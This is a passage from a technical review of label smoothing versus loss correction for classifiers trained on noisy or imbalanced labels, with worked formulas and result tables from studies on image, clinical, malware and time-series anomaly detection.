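recorded positive: [(1 − e0) × positive loss − e1 × negative loss] / (1 − e0 − e1)

recorded negative: [(1 − e1) × negative loss − e0 × positive loss] / (1 − e0 − e1)

If labellers miss 30% of positives and wrongly flag 1% of negatives, loss correction gives a recorded positive a weight of 1.43 on the loss for a positive label and −0.43 on the loss for a negative label, to make up for the positives that lost their labels. For a recorded negative, the weights are 1.01 on the negative-label loss and −0.01 on the positive-label loss, so its loss hardly changes. Smoothing cannot treat the classes differently like this, but it doesn't need an estimate of either error rate.

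### Why smoothing can still help

Dividing the smoothed loss by 1 − r, which does not affect training in principle, shows what smoothing adds:

ordinary loss + r / [2(1 − r)] × [−log p − log(1 − p)]

The bracket does not depend on the label. It is smallest at p = 0.5, at 1.39, and rises to 4.6 at p = 0.99, so smoothing penalizes confidence. For a linear classifier, Lukasik and colleagues proved that this penalty is lowest when all the weights are zero, so it shrinks the weights, as standard weight penalties do.

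With squared error and centred features, label smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − r. This shrinkage changes neither the ranking of cases nor the boundary between classes, so it does not correct errors caused by wrong labels. With cross-entropy, smoothing can move the boundary, as Lukasik and colleagues showed on artificial data. They generated two tight clusters of points, one negative and one positive, and relabelled 5% of the negatives as positive. Logistic regression then put its boundary too close to the negatives, and smoothing moved it back towards the middle.

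Because 5% of the labels in the negative cluster are flipped, the model's output at the centre of that cluster stays near 0.05, or log-odds of −2.9. The labels in the positive cluster are all correct, so the log-odds there keep growing. A linear model's log-odds must cross zero on the line between the two clusters, and the crossing moves closer to the negative cluster as the positive log-odds grow. Label smoothing limits this shift by capping the positive log-odds.

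| Smoothing rate | Log-odds at negative centre | Log-odds at positive centre | Boundary, as share of the way from negatives to positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | grows without limit | moves towards 0% |
| 0.01 | −2.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 2.9 | 43% |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 47% |

The correct boundary is at 50%. Smoothing gets close to it without any information about which labels are wrong, although the equal size of the two clusters makes this easier.

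Real label flips can have the same benefit. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (Lee and Barber, 2021) showed that random flips at rate e give, on average, the clean loss plus the penalty above, with 2e in place of r. If a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, logistic regression has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss. With a few wrong labels, very large weights raise the loss, so a best solution exists.

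In a simulation with 50 features, a small share of flipped labels substantially lowered the test loss with 400 training examples but brought no noticeable improvement with 2,000. The accompanying theory gives an upper bound on the loss, and the flip rate that minimises this bound shrinks as the sample grows, falling about eightfold between 10,000 and a million examples. These results cover linear classifiers with few features relative to the sample size, and they concern the logistic loss, not the number of errors. They aren't a reason to flip labels on purpose, since label smoothing supplies the same penalty without the randomness.

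For deep networks, Ko, Yi and Yun (2022) proved in *A Gift from Label Smoothing* that the label smoothing penalty is lowest when the network's internal features are zero. Under further assumptions, this makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, both the features and this sensitivity shrank as the smoothing rate rose. A less sensitive network has more trouble giving a mislabelled example a different output from its correctly labelled neighbours.

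Memorisation also happens late in training, which gives a penalty time to work. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network and finds that it fits all the correctly labelled examples before it fits any mislabelled ones. As the loss converges, the network begins to use incidental features of the mislabelled examples to fit their wrong labels, and its performance on new data gets worse. The analysis justifies stopping early and discarding suspect examples, but it does not cover smoothing.

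### Lukasik and colleagues' experiments

Lukasik and colleagues tested which effect is stronger in practice by replacing 20% of the training labels in three image datasets with random ones and keeping the test labels clean. They trained each network five times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Test accuracy (%) | No remedy | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
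| CIFAR-10, rate 0.1 | 80.44 | 83.95 | 80.78 | 77.23 |
| CIFAR-100, rate 0.1 | 57.06 | 60.70 | 61.29 | 53.91 |
| ImageNet, best rate tried | 70.86 | 71.55 | 73.35 | not reported |

In the first two rows, the researchers set the corrections for about half the true amount of noise. When they assumed more noise, the corrections did better, and forward correction beat smoothing on both datasets. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, smoothing did best at r = 0.2, where it gained 0.69 points, while forward correction gained 2.49. At r = 0.6, smoothing scored 70.59%, which was worse than no remedy.

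Smoothing helped most on the mislabelled images. On CIFAR-100, the network without smoothing assigned 39.9% of the mislabelled training images to their true class and 17.9% to their wrong recorded class. With smoothing at r = 0.2, these figures were 53.0% and 8.3%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images also rose, from 86.8% to 88.3%. So smoothing changed which class the network chose, as well as lowering its confidence in memorised errors.

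Label smoothing made the network less confident in both wrong and correct labels, while forward and backward correction made it more confident in both. Calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy, often got worse. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two was 0.111 without a remedy, 0.108 with smoothing at r = 0.1 and 0.156 at r = 0.2. Forward correction raised it to at least 0.153 and backward correction to at least 0.214. An operator who sets thresholds from the outputs would need to recalibrate them on clean cases after any of these treatments.

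The benefit can also carry over to distillation, in which a "student" network trains on the outputs of a "teacher". Earlier work had found that smoothing the teacher's labels hurts the student when the data is clean. Lukasik and colleagues found that it helps with 20% label noise. The student's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 64.0% to 64.5% on CIFAR-100.

### The best smoothing rate and why it can be negative

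If flips already act like smoothing, noisy data needs less smoothing than clean data. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, turned this into a rule. Let r* be the best rate on clean labels. Symmetric flips at rate e multiply the distance between the average targets of the two classes by 1 − 2e, and smoothing at rate r multiplies it by 1 − r. To reproduce the best clean targets, the two factors together must equal 1 − r*:

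(1 − r)(1 − 2e) = 1 − r*

Solving for r gives

best r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

With r* = 0.2:

| Flip rate e | Best r | Target for a recorded positive | Target for a recorded negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

At e = 0.1, the flips alone provide the right amount of smoothing. At higher e, the rule gives a negative r, which puts the targets outside the range from 0 to 1. The network's outputs remain ordinary probabilities, and only the weights in the loss change. At r = −1, for example, an example labelled positive contributes 1.5 times the positive loss minus half the negative loss. When r* is 0, the rule gives r = −2e/(1 − 2e), which is exactly backward correction.

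With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the best r falls to zero when the error rate e reaches r*(K − 1)/K. For r* = 0.2, that is an error rate of 18% with ten classes and 10% with two.

The rule is dangerous if the operator overestimates e, because the average target for a truly positive case then goes above 1 and the loss no longer has a minimum. On Waveform, a small two-class data set, Wei and colleagues found that with e = 0.1 the recommended r = −0.25 gave a training loss of 0.198, close to the 0.180 on clean labels. At r = −0.67 the loss was −28, and at r = −1.5 it was about −62,000, because the network could lower it indefinitely by becoming more confident.

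Even the correct rate has this problem on any single example, because each example has a negative weight of its own. On CIFAR, networks trained with negative smoothing from the start often settled on poor solutions. The researchers therefore also tried training normally before switching to smoothed targets, and reported whichever approach worked better.

### How well the rule predicts accuracy

For symmetric noise, an ideal two-class classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions at every r below 1. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training, which the rule does not model. The rule may still correctly indicate whether a higher or lower r is better. On Splice, another small data set, Wei and colleagues compared rates from 0.8 down to −8. With clean labels, accuracy was 98.0% at r = 0.8 and 94.3% at r = −8. With 40% of the labels flipped,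 it was 76.0% at r = 0.8 and 84.5% at r = −8.

The rule predicts the size of the best rate less well. On clean Splice data, accuracy hardly varied between r = 0 and r = 0.8, so r* is hard to identify. If r* is 0, the rule gives a best rate of −0.67 at e = 0.2, but the best results came at −4 and −8.

Larger networks give a more divided picture. The researchers report the best test accuracy that each method achieved, which flatters all of them.

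| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Positive smoothing | Negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric noise | 86.45 | 90.24 | 89.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 74.04 | 75.01 | 77.82 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric noise | 38.27 | 41.63 | 46.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% asymmetric noise | 88.59 | 90.61 | 90.02 |
| CIFAR-100, human labelling errors | 55.50 | 55.84 | 58.59 |
| Clothing1M, errors from web labels | 68.94 | 73.44 | 74.24 |

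Positive smoothing works better than negative smoothing on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, and negative smoothing works better once most labels are wrong. The ImageNet result of Lukasik and colleagues also fits the rule poorly. With a thousand classes, 20% noise and an r* of 0.1, the rule gives a best smoothing rate of about −0.12, yet positive rates up to 0.4 improved accuracy.

Neither version was the best remedy available. In the same comparison, on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, peer loss reached 53.7% accuracy and a method designed to stop networks memorising wrong labels reached 60.5%. Peer loss takes the loss on each example and subtracts the loss on a randomly chosen example paired with a label from another example, so a network gains nothing from predictions that ignore the features. It can be used without knowing how often labels are flipped, and when the recorded classes are equally common it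 amounts to extreme negative smoothing.

### When one class has more errors than the other

A single smoothing rate cannot cancel two different flip rates. Suppose labellers miss 30% of the positives and make no other errors, and the best clean targets are 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging over the possible labels gives the targets that the network effectively learns from:

| Smoothing rate | Average target for true positives | Average target for true negatives |
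|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.50 |

The rule of Wei and colleagues, applied to the cleaner class, gives r = 0.2. This makes the negative target correct but leaves the positive target far too low. Setting r to −1 corrects the positive target but makes the negative target wrong, and the loss on negatives would then have no minimum. Their theorem gives the leftover error a weight of (e1 − e0)(1 − r*) / (1 − 2e0), here 0.24. This error makes the network overconfident in the class with fewer label errors and underconfident in the class with more.

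A detector trained on data with many missed positives will be too confident that ambiguous cases are benign. If spurious positives are the more common error, it will be too confident that those cases are anomalous. Loss correction with separate flip rates removes this bias, as does moving the threshold by the formula for class-conditional noise, but neither positive nor negative smoothing does. Consistent with this, negative smoothing was no better than positive smoothing in experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, and the difference at 30% was not statistically significant.

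### Cases seen once and cases seen many times

Two theories give opposite advice for the same data. When there are two classes, 10% of labels are flipped and clean data would need no smoothing, the rule of Wei and colleagues gives a smoothing rate of r = −0.25, while *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020) recommends r = 0.2.

Chen and colleagues assume a network that memorises every training target, so that it outputs 1 − r/2 for the recorded class of each example. A share 1 − e of the recorded classes is right. Measured against the true labels, the average loss is

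−(1 − e) log(1 − r/2) − e log(r/2)

which is lowest when r/2 = e. At e = 0.1 this gives r = 0.2 and a loss of 0.33. Without smoothing the loss is infinite, because the network is certain of its answers and 10% of them are wrong. The measured test loss on CIFAR-10 and on a set of handwritten digits followed the predicted pattern closely.

Label smoothing improves only the network's confidence estimates. A network that outputs 0.9 instead of 1 for a spurious positive still raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Tuning the smoothing parameter r can also go wrong if the validation labels contain errors at the same rate as the training labels. At an error rate of e = 0.1, a training label agrees with an independently recorded validation label only 82% of the time, and the validation loss is lowest at r = 0.36, nearly twice the right value.

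Which of the two recommendations applies depends on how many labels the network can average for each kind of case. If it trains on thousands of near-identical examples whose labels are wrong independently of one another, it learns the noisy posterior, and more smoothing only blurs that further. When there is only one example of a kind, the network has no other labels to average, so nothing indicates whether that label is right.

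Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analysed the situations in between. Suppose a kind of case appears several times in the training data, each time with an independently drawn label, and the network memorises the share of positive labels. Loss correction replaces that share by

corrected share = (share of positive labels − e) / (1 − 2e)

and caps the result between 0 and 1. At e = 0.2, a benign case with one positive label out of five gets a corrected share of 0, which is right. With three positive labels out of five, the correction raises the share from 0.60 to 0.67 and makes the mistake worse. Loss correction moves the network towards whatever the majority of the labels show, and smoothing moves it towards 0.5. Smoothing therefore beats correction exactly when most of the labels for that case are wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, the chance of this falls quickly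 as the case becomes more common:

| Times the case appears | Chance that most of its labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 25 | 0.04% |

Liu concludes that errors on frequent cases do more damage overall but are easier to repair, and that existing remedies often fail on rare cases. Liu describes smoothing as a safe choice for rare cases. For a case seen once at e = 0.2, loss correction is right 80% of the time, while smoothing at r = 0.2 is right 74% of the time if the network picks a class at random according to its output, as in Liu's analysis. Smoothing suits operators who would lose more from a confident mistake than from a general loss of confidence.

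Neither label smoothing nor loss correction works when a labelling rule gets a whole kind of case wrong. For example, a time-window rule can label routine look-ups as anomalies. Smoothing at r = 0.1 only lowers the target for these look-ups from 1 to 0.95, and loss correction based on the average flip rate makes the network more confident that they are anomalies.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have used labels with real errors and noise that differs between classes. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, trained a language model to tell difficult sentences from simple ones. They labelled every Wikipedia sentence difficult and every sentence from Vikidia, a children's encyclopedia, simple. Many labels were wrong because Wikipedia also contains simple sentences. Difficult sentences outnumbered simple ones by about 15 to 1 in English and 6 to 1 in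 French.

| AUC on hand-cleaned test sentences | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Smoothing, with suspect sentences rejected | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Estimated flip rates used to correct predictions | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Suspects removed by clustering | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Khallaf and Sharoff tested smoothing rates from 0 to 0.2 and found that 0.1 worked best, while rates of 0.15 or more made predictions worse. This supports light smoothing under natural label errors, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. Their method also flagged 20% of the English sentences and 25% of the French ones as noise, so filtering may account for much of the gain. The English model without a remedy did little better than chance, while the French one did well with the same kind of label errors, which suggests that something else also went wrong in the English training.

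Loss correction can do more harm than the label errors it is supposed to correct if the flip rates are badly estimated. In the French experiment, the researchers estimated the rates from sentences that the clustering method had flagged, and AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.77.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested whether each example should have its own smoothing. Their training method, IVON, learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. In logistic regression this is equivalent to shifting each label by

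prediction at the average weights − average prediction over the range of weights

The method shifts each label towards the class that the network already predicts. If the network's log-odds for an example are 2, with a standard deviation of 1, a positive label becomes about 1.04. If the log-odds are −2, the same label becomes about 0.96. The method therefore applies slight negative smoothing to labels that match the network's prediction and positive smoothing to labels that contradict it. Shifts are small where the network's predictions are certain and larger near the decision boundary.

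IVON beat uniform smoothing at every rate tried. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of the labels changed to the next class in the list, it was 9.1 percentage points more accurate than the best uniform rate. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10 when the error rate varied by class. With error rates from 45% to 90%, uniform smoothing stayed at about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, while IVON still learned. IVON also did better on Clothing1M, where the label errors are real. Part of its advantage probably comes from the randomness it also adds to the features and the weight updates.

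An earlier version of the same idea set the smoothing rate of each example to one minus the probability that the network gave to its recorded label. Ko and colleagues report that, combined with small extra classifiers attached to the middle layers, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise from 78.2% to 88.0%. These methods depend on the network's early predictions. If the network gives a correct label low probability because the case is unusual, they weaken the label anyway, and correctly labelled attacks of a new type are often unusual.

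*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) still lists smoothing among the remedies for imperfect labels and describes an alternative, label relaxation, which replaces the single target with a range. With a tolerance of 10%, an output of at least 0.9 for the recorded class is not penalised, and the penalty grows as the output falls further below 0.9. Smoothing at r = 0.1 penalises an output of 0.99 because it is above the target of 0.95. Relaxation lets the network stay confident about clear cases, but the network can also memorise a wrong label and output 0.99 for it without penalty.

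## Label smoothing when positives are rare

With two equally common classes, uniform smoothing lowers the positives' targets by the same total amount as it raises the negatives', so the average target stays at 50%. When positives are rare, the total increase is far larger than the total decrease, so the average target rises. The outputs then no longer estimate the probability of a positive label, and a threshold set without accounting for this can make every event raise an alarm.

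### A million events at r = 0.1

Take the million events with 1,000 positives again, this time with every label correct, and smooth the labels at r = 0.1.

| | Events | Target for each | Total positive target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 1,000 | 0.95 | 950 |
| Negatives | 999,000 | 0.05 | 49,950 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.0509 on average | 50,900 |

Smoothing raises the mean target from 0.1% to 5.1%, and the negatives supply 98% of the sum of the smoothed targets. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) describes such distortion of the training data as inevitable with smoothing. On average, the loss is the same as if 5% of the labels in each class had been flipped at random.

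A classifier that fits these targets perfectly outputs 0.9 × posterior + 0.05. This keeps events in the same order, so AUC does not change, but the thresholds must move.

| Clean posterior at which alarms should start | Threshold on the smoothed output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.059 |
| 0.001 | 0.0509 |

An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.01 gets a million alarms, because no output is below 0.05. Tests at a threshold of 0.5 would not reveal the problem, but setting the threshold from the scores of a benign reference set avoids it.

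### What finite data and limited models add

In the last two rows of that table, a tenfold difference in risk changes the output by only 0.008. With hard labels, treating a one-in-a-thousand event as a one-in-a-hundred event adds 0.0067 to the expected loss on that event. With smoothing at r = 0.1, the same mistake adds 0.0006, about eleven times less, so the loss pushes a network with limited capacity or a short training run much less strongly to separate the two. Converting the output back to a posterior doesn't remove any imprecision in the output. An output of 0.051 ± 0.005 corresponds to a posterior of 0.001 ± 0.006.

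Smoothing can also improve the ranking, since hard labels may not produce the best classifier when the sample is small. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analysed linear classifiers trained with smoothing or a related penalty on large log-odds in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. When a line can separate the training data, hard labels lead to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the few cases closest to it. Smoothing gives each case a finite target, about ±2.9 in log-odds at r = 0.1, and training brings the log-odds of all the cases as close as possible to their targets. For normally distributed data, the result is Fisher's linear discriminant, which uses the averages and spread of the whole sample.

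In their idealised model, one direction separates the classes without any noise, and the other directions contain only noise. The penalty reduces the number of training examples needed to find the right direction from two per feature to one. Any penalty above zero changes the direction the classifier learns, and the change varies little with the penalty's strength, especially when the data is close to bell-shaped. A small r may therefore give most of this benefit while distorting the outputs much less than a large one. However, the analysis treats the two classes as mirror images and gives the classifier no intercept, so it leaves out the effect of class imbalance. The numerical tests also used a squared penalty on the log-odds instead of label smoothing.

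### Confident mistakes

Smoothing can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its errors, even when its accuracy improves. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence is high and pass the other cases to a person. They trained networks only on ImageNet photographs, with different values of r, and tested them on 40,000 photographs mixed with 50,889 sketches of the same thousand kinds of object. The table shows how many errors one network, a ResNet-50, made among the 9,088 answers with the highest confidence.

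| Smoothing rate | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

A second model with a different architecture showed the same pattern less strongly. The sketches were the larger problem in both absolute and relative terms, which matters to an operator whose network starts to carry new kinds of legitimate traffic.

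Xia and colleagues trace the problem to the training gradient. In a two-class detector, smoothing adds r × (0.5 − true posterior) to the push on an event's log-odds. Suppose two events both score 0.5, but one has a 90% chance of being an attack and the other 10%. Hard labels push the first event's log-odds up by 0.4 and the second's down by 0.4. Smoothing at r = 0.1 reduces both pushes to 0.36. A network still ranks events correctly once it fits perfectly, but until then it corrects its mistakes more slowly.

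Their two-class tests showed a weaker effect in the same direction. They trained small networks to predict whether bank customers would accept an offer and whether visitors to an online shop would buy something. At r = 0.6, accuracy hardly changed, but the confident predictions contained more errors. The estimates are imprecise because the networks made few errors. Also, r = 0.6 is much higher than usual. A network that judged film reviews also made more confident errors with smoothing, although fewer errors overall.

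For classifiers with many classes, Xia and colleagues recovered most of the lost ability by dividing each case's class scores by their norm before comparing cases. This doesn't help a two-class detector, because the centring step they recommend makes the two scores equal and opposite, and dividing by the norm then gives every case the same confidence.

### Smoothing only the majority class

Uniform smoothing lowers the targets of the few positives, which a classifier trained on imbalanced data already tends to score too low. Tallec, Dapogny and Bailly therefore smooth only the majority class in *Fighting Noise and Imbalance in Action Unit Detection Problems* (2023). Their networks detect small facial muscle movements in video, and most of these movements appear in fewer than one frame in ten. Annotators often overlook subtle movements, so the method is meant to counter missed positives and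 overconfidence in the negative class.

Positives keep a target of 1. When they are the minority, each negative gets

negative target = (strength / 2) × (1 − 2π) / (1 − π)

At a strength of 1, the average target is 50%. Tallec and colleagues call the method Robin Hood smoothing. They chose a strength of 0.25 by cross-validation because higher strengths added too many false positives. They tested the method on DISFA, which has about 100,000 images of 27 people.

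| Training | Mean F1 on DISFA |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 63.0 ± 1.9 |
| Uniform smoothing, r = 0.1 | 62.0 ± 1.8 |
| More weight on the rarer movements | 61.7 ± 2.1 |
| Majority-only smoothing | 65.8 ± 1.4 |

On a second collection, where positives are more common, F1 rose from 61.9 to 63.0. The drop from uniform smoothing is within the spread of the results, but the gain from majority-only smoothing on DISFA is larger than the spread.

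Part of that gain may come from a change in the effective threshold. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a smoothing strength of 0.25 gives each negative a target of 0.125. This has the same effect as spurious positives with e0 = 0.125, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a clean posterior of 0.43. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, which would be about 0.33 here. If the classifiers used a threshold of 0.5, majority-only smoothing moved the effective threshold closer to that value. The comparison did not include hard labels with a lower threshold.

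The same calculation applies to missed positives. In the earlier example, where labellers miss 30% of the positives, a negative target of 0.125 lowers the clean posterior at which alarms start from 0.71 to 0.61, and a target of 0.23 would lower it to the intended 0.5. Lowering the threshold has the same effect without retraining. Majority-only smoothing has a further benefit if it also stops a network from memorising the missed positives, but separating that benefit from the threshold shift would require a test with tuned thresholds.

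Other methods vary the smoothing rate by class, mostly to reduce overconfidence in common classes. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021) and *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) both smooth common classes more than rare ones. *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023) argues for smoothing rare classes more, but its formula divides the base rate by one minus the class's share of the data, which gives the larger class the higher rate. For the million events, a base rate of 0.1 would become 0.1001 for the positives and 100 for the negatives, although a smoothing rate can't exceed 1.

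### Smoothing towards the prevalence

An operator who wants softer labels without changing the average can move each target towards the prevalence instead of towards 0.5:

target = (1 − r) × hard target + r × π

This variant is aimed at overconfidence alone. The table compares it with the other two, for the million events with correct labels.

| Targets | Positive | Negative | Mean target | Output for a clean posterior of 0.01 |
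|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Uniform, r = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.1% | 0.059 |
| Majority-only, strength 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 12.6% | 0.134 |
| Towards the prevalence, r = 0.1 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.0091 |

With the threshold left at 0.01, a detector trained with the last variant raises alarms once the clean posterior reaches 0.011, so the error is negligible. At a threshold of 0.5, it raises them only once the clean posterior reaches 0.56, because smoothing lowers the target for positives by a tenth and barely raises the target for negatives. The argument for this variant is based on arithmetic, since the experiments with rare positives by Tallec and others tested different targets.

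### Softening only the doubtful labels

Smoothing helps most clearly with rare events when the labelling rule indicates which labels are doubtful. In *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022) trained networks to warn doctors that an intensive-care patient would suffer circulatory failure within 12 hours. Positives made up 4.3% of the time points. A reading taken 11 hours and 55 minutes before the failure counts as positive and one taken ten minutes earlier as negative, although the patient's condition may be the same.

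Their method replaces the sudden jump with a gradual rise. For a reading taken Δ hours before the event, with a warning period of h hours, the version that worked best uses

target = (e^(−γΔ) − e^(−2γh)) / (1 − e^(−2γh))

The target rises from 0 at 2h before the event to 1 at the event, and γ controls how steeply. With h = 12 hours and γ = 0.1, for example, the target is 0.08 at 18 hours before the event, 0.23 at 12 hours and 0.50 at 6 hours. The smoothing therefore changes the labels of doubtful positives and also raises the targets of late negatives above 0.

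Yèche and colleagues set each alarm threshold to give 50% precision, so a shift in the outputs cannot explain the differences. They averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Training | Area under precision–recall curve | Positive time points caught | Failures with at least one warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 39.1% | 29.3% | 82.8% |
| Uniform smoothing | 39.3% | 29.9% | 83.8% |
| Smoothing by time to the event | 40.6% | 32.3% | 92.5% |

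Of the 2,045 failures in the test data, the network with hard labels missed about 350 and the one with time-based smoothing missed 152. Uniform smoothing made almost no difference. The gains were smaller on a second task, predicting death within 24 hours at a prevalence of 2.1%, where the share of deaths with a warning rose from 69.7% to 71.8%. The time-based method did slightly worse than hard labels close to the 12-hour boundary and better long before and just before the event. Errors near the boundary matter less to doctors because the result is either a slightly early warning or a missed chance to warn very early.

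When intrusion data is labelled by attack window, the labels near the start and end of each window are also doubtful. An operator could soften those labels, but this would not correct the labels of routine look-ups in the middle of a window.

Softening only the labels in which a model has low confidence is riskier. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) warns that methods for finding mislabelled examples tend to flag rare positives because they are hard to predict. It recommends judging each class separately or adjusting the scores for the class averages.

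One filter that Khallaf and Sharoff tested trains two networks, each of which picks the low-loss sentences that the other learns from. In the French data, the simple sentences from the children's encyclopedia made up 14% of the total but 31% of the sentences that this filter flagged. By these figures, it flagged about 72% of the simple sentences and 27% of the difficult ones. AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.54. Their smoothing-based filter flagged the two classes almost exactly in proportion to their frequency.

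### Soft targets from a second model

A second classifier can supply a different soft target for every case. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, did this in a detector of malicious Android apps, trained on 75,000 apps of which a tenth were malware. A random forest first scores each app, and the network's target is

(1 − weight) × recorded label + weight × forest's score

If the forest's scores are accurate posteriors, the mean target stays at the prevalence and the thresholds do not need to change. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues use the soft targets to defend against attackers who disguise malware, because they expect hard labels to produce brittle boundaries. They were not trying to correct labelling errors. In their experiments, the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features of an app. The table gives their results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, converted to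 counts.

| Weight on the forest | Malware caught, of 1,250 | False alarms, of 5,000 benign apps | Malware caught after up to 25 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 943 | 19 | 191 |
| 0.2 | 967 | 23 | 257 |
| 0.4 | 991 | 39 | 205 |

A weight of 0.2 helped against disguised malware. A weight of 0.4 caught more of the undisguised malware but doubled the false alarms. In a million apps with 1,000 malicious ones, the 0.4 weight would catch 38 more malicious apps and raise about 4,000 more false alarms, roughly 104 for each extra detection. When tuning the forest, the researchers included extra weight on malware as an option, so the forest's scores may overstate the risk. That would raise the targets, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

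The winning entry in a 2025 malware-detection competition combined soft targets, at a weight of 0.5, with training on disguised examples and a sequence of models, so its results do not show what effect the soft targets had on their own. Soft targets are also a weak defence against systematic labelling errors, because a forest trained on the same labels learns the same mistaken rule and its scores agree with the wrong labels.

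### RedLamp and its eleven kinds of synthetic anomaly

Obata, Matsubara and Sakurai (2025), in *Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies*, use soft labels to counter two errors: hidden anomalies in the training data and synthetic anomalies that are actually normal. Their detector, RedLamp, cuts a time series into windows of 100 steps and makes eleven distorted copies of each window. The distortions are a spike, a reversed stretch, a change of speed, added noise, a flat stretch, a moving average, a change of scale, a drifting baseline, a change of scale with a shift, an upside-down stretch, and a stretch copied from another time.

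A classifier then learns to sort the windows into twelve classes, one for the original windows and one for each of the eleven distortions. The soft target for each class is 0.78 times its hard target plus 0.01, and the normal class gets a further 0.10.

| Window | Target for "normal" | Target for its own distortion | Target for each other distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | none | 0.01 |
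| Synthetic anomaly | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

For a distorted window, uniform smoothing would give "normal" the same target as any other wrong class. RedLamp gives it eleven times as much, since a distorted window is more likely to be harmless than to be a different distortion. Obata and colleagues call this backward correction, but it makes the targets less certain, whereas the loss correction of that name does the opposite. Summed over the eleven distortions, the anomaly target is 0.11 for an original window and 0.89 for a synthetic anomaly, the same as in two-class smoothing at r = 0.22. Positives are not rare in this training set, because eleven in twelve windows are synthetic anomalies.

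RedLamp also trains a network to rebuild the undistorted parts of each window. Its final score averages the rebuilding error and the classifier's total for the anomaly classes, each rescaled to the range 0 to 1, so the raised targets do not affect a threshold directly. Before computing that total, RedLamp drops any distortion whose average output over the whole test set exceeds 5%, to remove distortions that turn out to be normal. For example, a moving average hardly changes a slowly varying blood-pressure signal, so the classifier mistook ordinary readings for that distortion. This step requires a batch of test data and could hide a genuine kind of anomaly that was common in that batch.

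RedLamp's average VUS-PR across five data sets was 0.430, compared with 0.355 for CutAddPaste, which trains on synthetic anomalies with hard labels. VUS-PR is an area under the precision–recall curve that allows for small errors in an anomaly's recorded start and end.

To test the effect of contamination, Obata and colleagues took 250 series with anomaly-free training data and mixed anomalous windows into that data. At 5% contamination, RedLamp's VUS-PR fell by 1.8% from its clean-data score, from 0.492 to about 0.48, while CutAddPaste's fell by 15.5%, from 0.441 to about 0.37.

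The contaminating anomalies came from the same eleven generators that RedLamp trains on, which makes the test much easier for it. For every 100 normal windows, there were five contaminating anomalies, or about 0.45 of each kind, while RedLamp's training set contained at least 100 correctly labelled examples of each kind. The correctly labelled examples of each kind therefore outnumbered those mislabelled as normal by more than 200 to one. CutAddPaste makes its anomalies with a single recipe and had no correctly labelled examples of some kinds. An attack or fault unlike all eleven kinds could harm RedLamp more than the anomalies in this test did.

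The 13.7-point difference also reflects every other difference between the two detectors. Obata and colleagues ran a version of RedLamp with hard labels and conclude that soft labels help to keep it robust, but they show that comparison only as a curve. A two-class version trained on a single kind of synthetic anomaly lost much more performance than one trained on all eleven, which suggests that variety matters too. Soft labels probably make RedLamp more robust, but the published results do not quantify the effect.

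### Smoothing together with class weights

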